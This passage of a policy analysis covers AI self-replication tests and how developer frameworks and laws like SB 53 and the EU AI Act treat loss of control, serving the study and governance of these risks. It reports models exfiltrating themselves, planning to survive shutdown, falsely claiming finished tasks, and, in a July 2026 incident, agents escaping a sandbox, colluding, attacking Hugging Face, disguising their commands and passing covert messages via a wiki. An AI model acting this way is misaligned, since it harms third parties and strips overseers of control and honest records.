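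- obtaining its own weights from wherever its developer keeps them;
- getting money or computing power to run on;
- installing a working copy on a new machine;
- keeping that copy running and out of human hands.

The institute tested each ability with several practical tasks. In one, a model has to open an account with a cloud provider. In others, it has to get past an identity check or move a set of weights despite security measures of varying strength. Another task requires the model to set up a copy of itself on another machine, and the copy must then be able to do the same. The institute ran all the tasks in a sandbox and, where possible, simulated outside services such as banks and cloud companies.

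The institute tested seven leading models, and none could do all the steps. The best model had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 evaluations. It also exceeded 50% on the hardest versions of 9 of them.

"At least once in ten tries" is a generous standard. If a model succeeds on any one try with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. That reaches 50% when *p* is about 7%, so a model could meet this standard and still fail more than nine in ten tries at a task. Whether the standard is right depends on how many tries a model would get in practice, which might be hundreds if nobody is watching but will be fewer than ten if the developer notices the first failed attempt.

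The models were good at tasks with clear interfaces, such as navigating a cloud provider's website, renting a suitable machine and handling cryptocurrency. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check every time, although the institute expected this to change soon because image generators had improved since it ran the test. They also struggled to get past realistic protections on weights and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

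These scores could understate what the models can do, because the models occasionally claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't started, skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was a simulation.

According to the institute, a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate on its own, and a developer could use that as part of an argument that the model is safe. Passing the tasks doesn't show that a model can replicate, because it might manage each step separately and still fail to combine them. Suppose a model had a 60% chance at each of the four stages, independently. It would get through all four only about 13% of the time, but 20 independent attempts would give about a 94% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, however, since each failure gives somebody a chance to notice and close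 the gap.

### From under 5% to over 60%

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations for models going back to early 2023. The best model at the start of that period succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

Progress was fast but uneven. The five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did well at the early stages, getting money and computing power, but worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. The tasks were also simpler than they would be in reality, and a model outside the laboratory would have to do them in order without anyone noticing. The institute concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions at that time.

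I think the most informative comparison is with ordinary software work. In late 2023 the best models completed less than 5% of the institute's software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. The fact that both abilities improved doesn't prove a common cause, but it would be surprising if the improvements were unrelated. System administrators rent servers, install software on them and keep it running every day. If replication mostly requires general competence with computers, models will get better at it whether or not anyone wants them to.

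These figures cover models released up to October 2025, so they provide little direct evidence about the models of late 2026. The institute also noted that it may generally underestimate the upper limit of what models can do. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues relied on even older results. Their chart of replication tasks compares Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which were both well behind the leading models by then.

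### The Fudan experiments

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), the Fudan researchers wrote that existing AI systems could already make live copies of themselves. They placed a language model inside an agent "scaffold", software that gives the model tools, a routine for planning its next step and standing instructions. The agent then had to produce the copy without human help.

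They presented the result as contradicting the leading developers, who had reported during 2024 that their models couldn't self-replicate or even do some of the main sub-tasks. They also wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all placed self-replication at the highest level of their risk policies. This was already out of date for Anthropic, which had turned its replication threshold into a checkpoint two months earlier.

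In March 2025 the team tested more systems with the same procedure, and 11 out of 32 replicated themselves, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). The researchers also described cases in which systems exfiltrated themselves without explicit instructions, adapted when the new machine lacked necessary software or hardware, and planned ways to survive a shutdown command.

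The obvious objection is that copying on instruction in a prepared environment isn't escape, because whoever asked for the copy can switch it off. Of RepliBench's four abilities, such a test mainly covers the third, installing a working copy. It mostly leaves out getting past a developer's security, paying for a server and staying hidden, which are the abilities that would make a copy dangerous.

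I find this objection convincing against the phrase "red line", if that means the point where people can no longer stop the system. It doesn't refute the result, because a copy made on request is still self-replication, and 11 systems made one. A third of the field could do this in early 2025, which also supports the suspicion that copying is the easy part. A rule against models that can copy themselves would then cover many fairly ordinary systems.

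The cases of self-exfiltration without explicit instructions are harder to dismiss because they suggest some initiative by the system. But a system's task can prompt it to act even without explicit instructions. During a replication test, for example, it may move to another machine to complete the test. It would be much more worrying if an agent assigned to fix bugs did the same.

### Would a model copy itself unasked?

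Tests of ability can't show whether models would try to replicate without being told to, because the tests instruct them to do it. In its trends report, the UK AI Security Institute said there was no evidence so far of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Earlier, when it introduced RepliBench, the institute had suggested that the main barriers to models gaining independence might be limited capabilities rather than a lack of motivation.

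That suggestion was based on two experiments. In one, models tried to disable oversight and exfiltrate themselves to achieve goals researchers had given them. In the other, Anthropic researchers trained models by rewarding behaviour that conflicted with the models' existing values, and the models sometimes tried to exfiltrate their weights to preserve those values.

Bengio and colleagues cite a study that seems to be the first of these. In it, a model copied code and weights to a new server when it had the opportunity. This sounds like the copying experiment that California's legislative committee cited. But the researchers had only told the model that the weights were its own, so it did not actually copy itself. In parts of the study, they also instructed models to pursue a goal "at all costs", which most people don't tell their coding assistants to do.

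The institute's two statements are compatible. Models may show some inclination to copy themselves when researchers give them a strong goal and an apparent threat to it, but none in ordinary use. How much this inclination matters depends on how often ordinary use resembles the experiments. Agents increasingly have demanding goals, long tasks and access to cloud accounts, so I expect ordinary use to become harder to distinguish from the experiments.

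### Were the developers right to stop tracking replication separately?

None of the three companies justified its decision by claiming that models couldn't replicate, so a rising score on RepliBench doesn't show that any of them was wrong.

In some ways the evidence supports the developers. The International AI Safety Report also says that detailed threat modelling is lacking, and Bengio and colleagues say it is still hard to tell at what threshold a model would be likely enough to undermine control to justify mandatory safeguards. This is close to OpenAI's argument that the threat models for ARA weren't mature. Software skills have grown alongside replication skills, which supports Anthropic's approach, because its checkpoint measures software engineering and would probably give some warning of replication too. The Fudan results suggest that a threshold based only on making a copy would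 have been a bad one, since many systems would have crossed it without being dangerous.

The evidence gives less support to the way OpenAI divided up the risk. Its definition of ARA mostly covers a model that rents machines, finds money and keeps itself running without much hacking. OpenAI left this part of the problem to further research, although the institute found models strongest at getting money and computing power. Stealing well-protected weights, which is closer to hacking, was one of the tasks models found hard, yet OpenAI kept thresholds for the hacking side of the problem.

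Anthropic's 2023 threshold was one success in ten tries on half the tasks. If Anthropic had applied this rule to RepliBench, the best model of early 2025 would probably have crossed the threshold on the standard versions, passing 15 of 20 evaluations, and just missed it on the hardest ones, passing 9. RepliBench's tasks differ from Anthropic's, and the comparison doesn't show whether the model was dangerous. But it suggests that the companies removed their thresholds just as models were becoming good at the early steps of self-replication.

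According to Bengio and colleagues, most leading developers test new models for abilities relevant to loss of control. However, these three companies no longer check the results against a separate replication threshold.

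## How do developers' legal compliance documents treat these risks?

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a voluntary safety framework and publish a separate compliance framework to meet SB 53 and other legal duties. Both compliance frameworks cover loss of control. OpenAI's takes much of its definition of loss of control from the EU Code but never mentions self-replication, which the Code names as a cause. In 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind updated their voluntary frameworks with thresholds for models that might sabotage important work or undermine human control, but neither company brought back a threshold for replication.

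### Two documents for one set of risks

The version of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* online in May 2026 is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws on advanced AI. In California, it is the framework that SB 53 requires large developers to publish. In the EU, it is the public summary of a fuller framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office because it signed the Code. OpenAI wrote that it would keep using its Preparedness Framework to define its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law.

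Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The company said this would be "our compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy", setting out what the company thinks best practice should be. In version 3.4 of that policy, effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic said it wanted to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, rather than expand it to cover every legal obligation.

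Merging the documents would be awkward because the companies and the law define catastrophe differently. SB 53 sets a far lower threshold for damage than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets for severe harm. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

The companies may also have a legal motive, though neither mentions one. SB 53 makes the promises in a compliance framework binding, so a company has reason to keep that document cautious and put its more ambitious goals in the voluntary one. The 2025 paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that regulators can use public assessments of frameworks to check whether companies meet the law and to find gaps that need new rules. An assessor now has to check which of a company's two documents contains a given promise.

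The companies' practices originally shaped the laws. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes voluntary frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. CSIS likewise found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. Lawmakers adopted the companies' method of assessing risks and publishing a framework, but added a list of risks that no longer matched the companies' own.

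### METR's specimen

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is useful for comparison because METR wrote it from the perspective of an imaginary developer trying to follow the EU Code. METR released it into the public domain, so any company can copy it. In November 2025, METR revised it to cover SB 53 too, adding a key that shows which passages came from which text.

METR repeated the Code's full sentence on loss of control, which lists self-replication among eight sources of the risk. METR also listed self-replication among the capabilities a developer considers when deciding which further risks to assess.

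However, METR did not write a risk tier for replication. In the August version, loss of control has two tiers. A model reaches the AI research tier if it can complete, half the time, realistic machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. It reaches the sabotage tier if it could cause any of five outcomes inside the company:

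- undermining security so that a model can exfiltrate itself;
- undermining safety research that people rely on to prevent a catastrophe;
- making a later model misaligned in a way that is irreversible or that nobody detects;
- subverting monitoring or other controls;
- setting up lasting "rogue internal deployments" with substantial computing power or other resources.

Rogue internal deployments could include unauthorised copies on the developer's own machines. But a model that could rent a server and install itself there might reach neither tier if it could not defeat the developer's security. METR therefore treated replication as one possible cause of a larger problem, much as the Code does.

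METR also matched each tier with safeguards. Before using a sabotage-tier model internally, the imaginary company would automatically monitor the model's written reasoning, give it only the permissions it needs, and require human oversight of high-stakes decisions. The company would also have people try to refute its argument that these measures are adequate.

In the November version, METR warned that it didn't believe the specimen was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. A company whose document matches the specimen has therefore copied the law's wording, but may still be unsafe.

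### OpenAI's definition, clause by clause

OpenAI defined loss of control by combining phrases from the EU Code and California's law. Under this definition, the risk stems from "the inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is close to the EU Code's wording. It includes "evading the controls of a model developer or user", a slightly altered version of California's phrase, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

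The crimes come from another part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. According to Mayer Brown (2025), that part covers these crimes and cyberattacks when a model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". OpenAI shortened this condition to "autonomous" and left out cyberattacks, presumably because it has a separate category for them.

OpenAI's resulting definition is broader than the EU's in one respect, because it counts autonomous theft as loss of control even if the agent's operators could switch it off at any time. The EU definition doesn't clearly cover that case, since the operators haven't lost the ability to shut the agent down.

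Later in the document, OpenAI repeated the EU definition and then gave a much shorter list of causes than the Code does.

| Cause of loss of control in the EU Code | In OpenAI's list? |
|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent or values | Yes |
| Self-reasoning | No |
| Self-replication | No |
| Self-improvement | Yes |
| Deception | Yes |
| Resistance to having its goals changed | No |
| Power-seeking | No |
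| Autonomously creating or improving AI | Partly, as "autonomous self-improvement" |

OpenAI could have copied METR's complete version, so it appears to have chosen the shorter list. It doesn't seem to have chosen very carefully, since two of the four items, "self-improvement" and "autonomous self-improvement", are nearly the same. The sentence containing the list is not enough on its own to show what OpenAI intended.

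The rest of the document doesn't mention self-replication or self-exfiltration. But OpenAI did include, under the heading of insider threats, the main safeguard that the Code suggests against self-exfiltration. It wrote that it runs models in sandboxes with "restricted egress by default", meaning limits on what the models can send out. If those limits worked, an agent couldn't upload its weights to a rented server.

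The omission probably doesn't break either set of rules by itself. SB 53 doesn't mention self-replication. The Code requires signatories to consider it as a source of risk, but OpenAI might do so in the fuller framework it gives the AI Office. The public can't tell from the summary whether OpenAI has considered how self-replication could lead to loss of control. The document also makes no commitment about self-replication that California could enforce.

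### OpenAI's three tiers

OpenAI also set out three tiers for loss of control, based on a model's autonomy, its ability to deceive and its potential to take unauthorised action:

- **Tier 1:** The model reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but isn't close to expert humans. It deceives people only in narrow situations that strongly prompt it to.
- **Tier 2:** The model has roughly the impact of an expert on long, complex tasks. It can reliably evade detection by a variety of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning.
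- **Tier 3:** The model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works by itself for long periods. It is so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect, or rule out, that it is evading human control.

One of the examples at Tier 3 is a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". This is the closest OpenAI's document comes to autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). But the example doesn't mention a model copying itself, and it is harder to meet than Google DeepMind's old autonomy level, which didn't require a model to acquire resources while people were actively trying to stop it.

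The tiers also combine two abilities that a model may not have together. An agent might program as well as an expert and be able to copy itself to a rented server, but write its whole plan in reasoning that its developer can read. It would be too capable for Tier 1, but it wouldn't meet the description of Tier 2 because it couldn't hide. OpenAI would have to use judgement to place it. Its process allows for this, because the company weighs all the available evidence when deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. It has also sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

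OpenAI called the tiers "exploratory" and wrote that they may change substantially, except those for AI self-improvement risks. The exception matches OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which tracks self-improvement but not ARA. OpenAI has therefore applied its own priorities to a risk category that the Code made compulsory.

The Code requires tiers to be measurable, but OpenAI's descriptions contain no success rates or task lengths, unlike METR's AI research tier. "Reliably evade detection" could mean 90% of the time or 99%. OpenAI wrote that it decides in advance what test performance suggests a model has reached a new tier, so it may have numbers that it did not publish in this document.

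OpenAI also didn't match safeguards to each tier. It promised more generally not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk until it has added enough safeguards. METR's November version calls for quick tests at every doubling of effective compute and before a model gets new tools, but OpenAI wrote only that it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations at suitable moments.

Coverage of unreleased models is also limited. OpenAI applies these processes to covered models that it has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" for risks from models circumventing oversight. The internal coverage resembles SB 53's item on internal use. The Code is broader and applies to an escape during training, which the processes in OpenAI's public summary might not cover.

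Even so, the laws had some effect. In a document written to satisfy regulators, OpenAI defined loss of control, described three tiers of it, and committed to estimating its probability and severity. OpenAI did less on harmful manipulation, which the Code also requires developers to address, and described no tiers for it.

### Anthropic's compliance framework

When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, it listed the risks as cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, and "AI sabotage and loss of control". It left out harmful manipulation, the remaining compulsory risk in the EU Code. By 23 July 2026, Anthropic had added it to the description on its Transparency Hub, a page about its safety practices. That was ten days before the Commission gained its power to enforce the AI Act's duties on these models, so Anthropic may have wanted to cover the Code's full list by then.

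According to both descriptions, the framework contains tiers for judging a model's capabilities against these risks and explains how Anthropic protects weights and responds to incidents. Neither description mentions self-replication.

Pairing loss of control with sabotage places more emphasis on what a model might do while it is still working for the company. Quietly weakening the developer's monitoring software is clearly sabotage, but it is less clear that an agent commits sabotage if it copies itself to a rented server and otherwise does its job well. That may still count as loss of control.

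Anthropic's compliance framework covers some risks for which its voluntary policy has no threshold. The Transparency Hub lists the voluntary thresholds, which cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and radiological and nuclear threats appear only in the description of the compliance framework.

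### Anthropic's voluntary policy in 2026

Anthropic had started to write more about loss of control before it rewrote its voluntary policy. If a model crossed the old AI research threshold, Anthropic had to make a detailed argument about misaligned goals. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but found this increasingly hard to establish with confidence. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026.

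Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The 3.x versions contain a threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A system meets the threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals by itself and to use subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

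This is effectively a threshold for loss of control, though it isn't called one. It depends on both what the system can do and how people use it, so a company could stay below the threshold by restricting a model's access. The definition doesn't include a model's ability to copy itself.

Anthropic also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. In 2023 it promised to pause training if the required safeguards weren't ready. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the world might end up less safe.

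For misaligned systems, the industry recommendation is for developers to argue strongly that their systems won't commit this kind of sabotage. Anthropic itself plans to describe its systems' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in public Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It expects to keep meeting the industry recommendation but doesn't guarantee that it will.

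Anthropic kept a conditional promise to delay. If it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It made a similar promise that applies if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. But a model counts as highly capable only if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that was excellent at replicating but mediocre at research would not trigger either promise. Anthropic has said it may also pause in other cases, but it has not committed to doing so.

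In 2024, Anthropic replaced the replication threshold in its policy with a checkpoint, which it has since removed. Version 3.4 mentions the checkpoint only in the changelog, and the policy no longer contains any stand-in for replication that would prompt further testing.

The subject has returned in another form, though. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic analysed several pathways by which a misaligned model could cause harm, including "Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", planting backdoors in code, and poisoning the data used to train later models. Anthropic therefore assesses and reports on the risk of a model escaping to outside computers, but no particular result commits the company to a particular response.

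### Google DeepMind's new level

Google DeepMind went further in restoring a threshold, after making its misalignment levels only illustrative in September 2025. In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published on 17 April 2026, it introduced "Tracked Capability Levels", meant to catch significant risks that appear below its main thresholds. One of these levels covers stealth and situational awareness.

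A model reaches this level when it can discover and use enough about its own situation, and get around basic oversight well enough, that the company can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". Google DeepMind used nearly the same definition in February 2025 for its first level of instrumental reasoning, but the commitments that follow it have changed. The company now promises to periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside Google. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

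Google DeepMind may accept the risk if safeguards have reduced that risk enough, or if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. This requirement applies to external releases and high-risk internal uses, but not to further development. Security must also be adequate, unless the company decides the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. That exception is a little odd for a model that might undermine human control, because anyone, including the model itself, could then download a copy.

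Google DeepMind associates this level with "significant but not severe" harm. A model that reaches it needs a risk assessment but not a safety case, the more demanding structured argument the company requires at its main thresholds. Those higher thresholds are based on a model's contribution to AI research, not its stealth. Version 3.1 omits the older second level of instrumental reasoning.

Google DeepMind hasn't restored self-replication in its compliance document either. It still says that security measures also protect against a model exfiltrating itself, but it sets no separate capability level for a model's ability to rent hardware and run copies of itself on it.

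Version 3.1 is a voluntary framework, but parts of it resemble the EU Code. The company now decides in a separate step whether a risk is acceptable, and reassesses a model when new capabilities could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting its risks. The company doesn't say in the document that it wrote these parts for the Code, so they could also reflect common practice.

### OpenAI and the other companies

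In version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, replication remains a research category, but high capability in any tracked category still calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project, a group that monitors changes to and violations of corporate safety policies, accuses OpenAI of evading such a rule. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as having high capability in cybersecurity. The group argues that this should have triggered the misalignment safeguards.

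The group also complains that AI companies write the standards they are graded against. This is true of the compliance frameworks too, because SB 53 and the Code both let companies set their own risk levels. OpenAI could therefore follow its loss-of-control tiers fully even if those tiers miss an agent that is poor at hiding.

There is less evidence about how Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon respond to the new laws. METR included all four in its survey of voluntary policies, but it used 2025 versions from before SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, dates Meta's framework to July 2025 and xAI's to August in its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), so both companies wrote these versions before SB 53 became law.

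xAI's framework covered loss of control, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found that the company's mitigations for this risk didn't correspond to its own threshold. As signatories of the EU Code, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have since had to assess loss of control for any model with systemic risk. Meta didn't sign the Code, so its duties come directly from the AI Act and, if it has trained a large enough model, from SB 53.

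The frameworks are hard to compare even where they cover the same risk. Bengio and colleagues note that companies differ in how they define tiers, how often they test and how much of a safety margin they leave. As their most drastic response, some companies would only pause development, while others might delete a model's weights. The table shows how METR, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treat the three relevant terms.

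| Document | Loss of control | Self-replication | Self-exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compliance frameworks** | | | |
| METR's specimen | Full EU definition; tiers for AI research and sabotage | Named as a cause, without a tier | Named under both tiers |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | EU and Californian wording; three mostly exploratory tiers | Not named | Not named, but models run in sandboxes |
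| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Covered together with sabotage, with tiers | Not in Anthropic's descriptions | Not in Anthropic's descriptions |
| **Voluntary frameworks** | | | |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | No tracked category | Research category, as part of ARA | No threshold |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | No threshold | No threshold, but analysed in a risk report |
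| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness | No threshold | Mentioned as a benefit of security measures |

### Anthropic's proposal for federal law

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed that Congress require large AI developers to test their most capable models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control and automated research. Developers would also have to publish the results, report incidents and hire independent evaluators. Anthropic included loss of control because, according to its announcement, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI systems acting outside their developers' control could become much harder to control as they improve.

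In the announcement, Anthropic also said that transparency alone was no longer enough because AI is advancing so quickly. It had supported SB 53, but now wanted the government to be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant catastrophic risk, and it offered several options for doing this. It also argued that Congress shouldn't override state laws without passing a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the proposal.

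Anthropic based its definition of catastrophic risk on SB 53 but applied its rules to smaller models, starting at 10²⁵ training operations instead of SB 53's 10²⁶. To be covered, a developer would also need more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development.

Anthropic's list of reportable incidents is close to California's, with one important difference. California requires developers to report exfiltrated weights only if injury results, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Anthropic removed that condition, so a developer would have to report any unauthorised exfiltration.

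Anthropic's proposal would settle whether a developer must report an agent that copies its weights to a rented server without hurting anyone. The developer would have to report the escape whether or not the agent had hidden anything, a distinction that matters a great deal in California. The report would be due within 15 days of the developer discovering the incident, or discovering facts that gave it good reason to believe one had happened.

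Anthropic also narrowed the same provision so that unauthorised access to weights would no longer count and a modification would have to be deliberate and malicious. These limits would exclude trivial events but not harmless escapes, whereas California's injury condition excludes both.

For loss of control itself, however, Anthropic kept the requirement that somebody die or suffer bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress the following month, doesn't have this requirement. The difference matters most for copies that never leave the company. If an agent openly started 50 unauthorised copies of itself on its developer's own computers and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably have nothing to report under Anthropic's proposal, because no weights would have left the company and nobody would have been deceived. Under the FRONTIER Act, it might have to report a loss of control.

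## What did the laws require when AI agents escaped a test in July 2026?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include a model evading its developer's control, but a state official said that the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. The EU's rules may have required a report, though it is unclear whether they apply to models that a company is still testing. When California sued OpenAI in November, it relied on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

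### The attack and its discovery

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off the safety filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, and nobody told them to attack another company. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

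METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack on Hugging Face to test runs that began on 7 July. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and by the end of 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which started on 11 July. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

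None of METR's main findings involves an agent copying itself or moving its model's weights. The attack is therefore a good test of what the laws require when a model evades control, but not of their wording on self-replication.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without knowing who was responsible. Its forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, The Decoder reported. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had carried it out. OpenAI had taken at least a week from the first signs of trouble to realise its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI later said the incident had also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

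### Why OpenAI didn't have to tell California

OpenAI knew about the attack by 21 July, so under SB 53's 15-day deadline any report to the state's Office of Emergency Services would have been due by 5 August. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In September a spokesperson for the office said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

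For three of the four kinds of incident on SB 53's list, Snow's conclusion is easy to follow.

Accessing, modifying or exfiltrating a model's weights without authorisation counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. No deaths or injuries were reported, and credentials are the only thing the agents are known to have stolen.

Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises also counts. The models engaged in two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and by evading their developer's control. But the attack fell far below the definition's threshold for deaths, injuries or damage.

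Loss of control is the most obvious description of what happened, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company for days without OpenAI knowing. But this category, too, requires death or bodily injury. In the July 2025 version of the bill, damage to property would have been enough, and the break-in to Hugging Face's servers might well have qualified. The legislature later deleted those words.

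### The exception for evaluations

Deception is harder to judge because it is the only category that doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. It counts only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exception covers only tests designed to elicit the deception. ExploitGym measures hacking ability and was not designed to test whether agents would deceive OpenAI. If any safety test qualified, the limit would have no purpose.

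METR also found that agents did a lot of research into faking, editing or deleting the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents successfully disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. They were trying to fool the scorer, which they wrongly expected to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating.

OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor, but this isn't very convincing. A developer also relies on transcripts to find out what its agents have done, so an agent that falsifies them interferes with monitoring whatever its motive. OpenAI's better argument is that the deception itself has to demonstrate the increased risk, and a few disguised commands may not. The alarming part of the episode was the attack on another company, which the agents could have carried out without falsifying anything.

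Snow spoke 16 days before METR published these findings, so he may have known less about the deception than the public does now. Still, the Office of Emergency Services defended the law's narrow scope in September, after METR's report came out.

The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". This is partly because the law keeps incident reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has had no reportable incidents or has failed to report some.

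Public information about the incident therefore comes largely from Hugging Face, OpenAI and the investigators OpenAI chose to let in. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident or what it planned to fix.

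METR also acknowledged that, when it edited the report, it took into account that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. It stands by its conclusions, but a regulator with a legal right to the information wouldn't have to worry about being invited back.

### Did the EU's rules apply?

If the EU Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applied, OpenAI's report was due by 26 July at the latest.

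The attack on Hugging Face comes closer to the AI Act's definition of a serious incident than a harmless escape would, because it had a victim. But the definition requires one of its listed harms, and a break-in that the victim detects and stops may not count as serious harm to property. When OpenAI disclosed the attack, it was also unclear whether the agents had taken any data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

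More basically, the Act may not apply to models in testing at all. It exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market, as MLex (2026) explained in September. The exemption doesn't cover testing in the real world, but the drafters don't seem to have anticipated a laboratory test that reaches the real world by accident.

The exemption seems to have stopped applying once the agents were inside another company's servers, because the reason for it is that laboratory work can be left alone when it affects nobody outside the laboratory. OpenAI could argue that the exemption still holds because it never chose to test its agents on anyone else's systems. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German lawmaker from the Greens, urged the European Commission to explain its interpretation as soon as possible.

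The duty to report also depends on timing, because Article 55 applies once a model is on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal one it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI described only the other model as pre-release. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it had no duty to report what Sol did.

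The Commission couldn't have fined OpenAI in July, because its enforcement powers didn't begin until 2 August. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies in Europe, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence", according to Tech Policy Press.

On 31 July, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The AI Office sent formal requests for information in August.

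OpenAI did send the AI Office an incident report, but it was about a different event. Researchers had discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, later acknowledged that OpenAI had filed a report but wouldn't say when. The date matters because the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the agents had taken over the wiki in the spring.

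Nothing was stolen from the wiki, and The Next Web noted that nobody had demonstrated any measurable harm. OpenAI still reported the event to Brussels, while California did not require a report on an attack with a real victim. OpenAI's report is only weak evidence that EU law required one, because the company was already answering the AI Office's questions and had good reason to file even if it thought it didn't have to.

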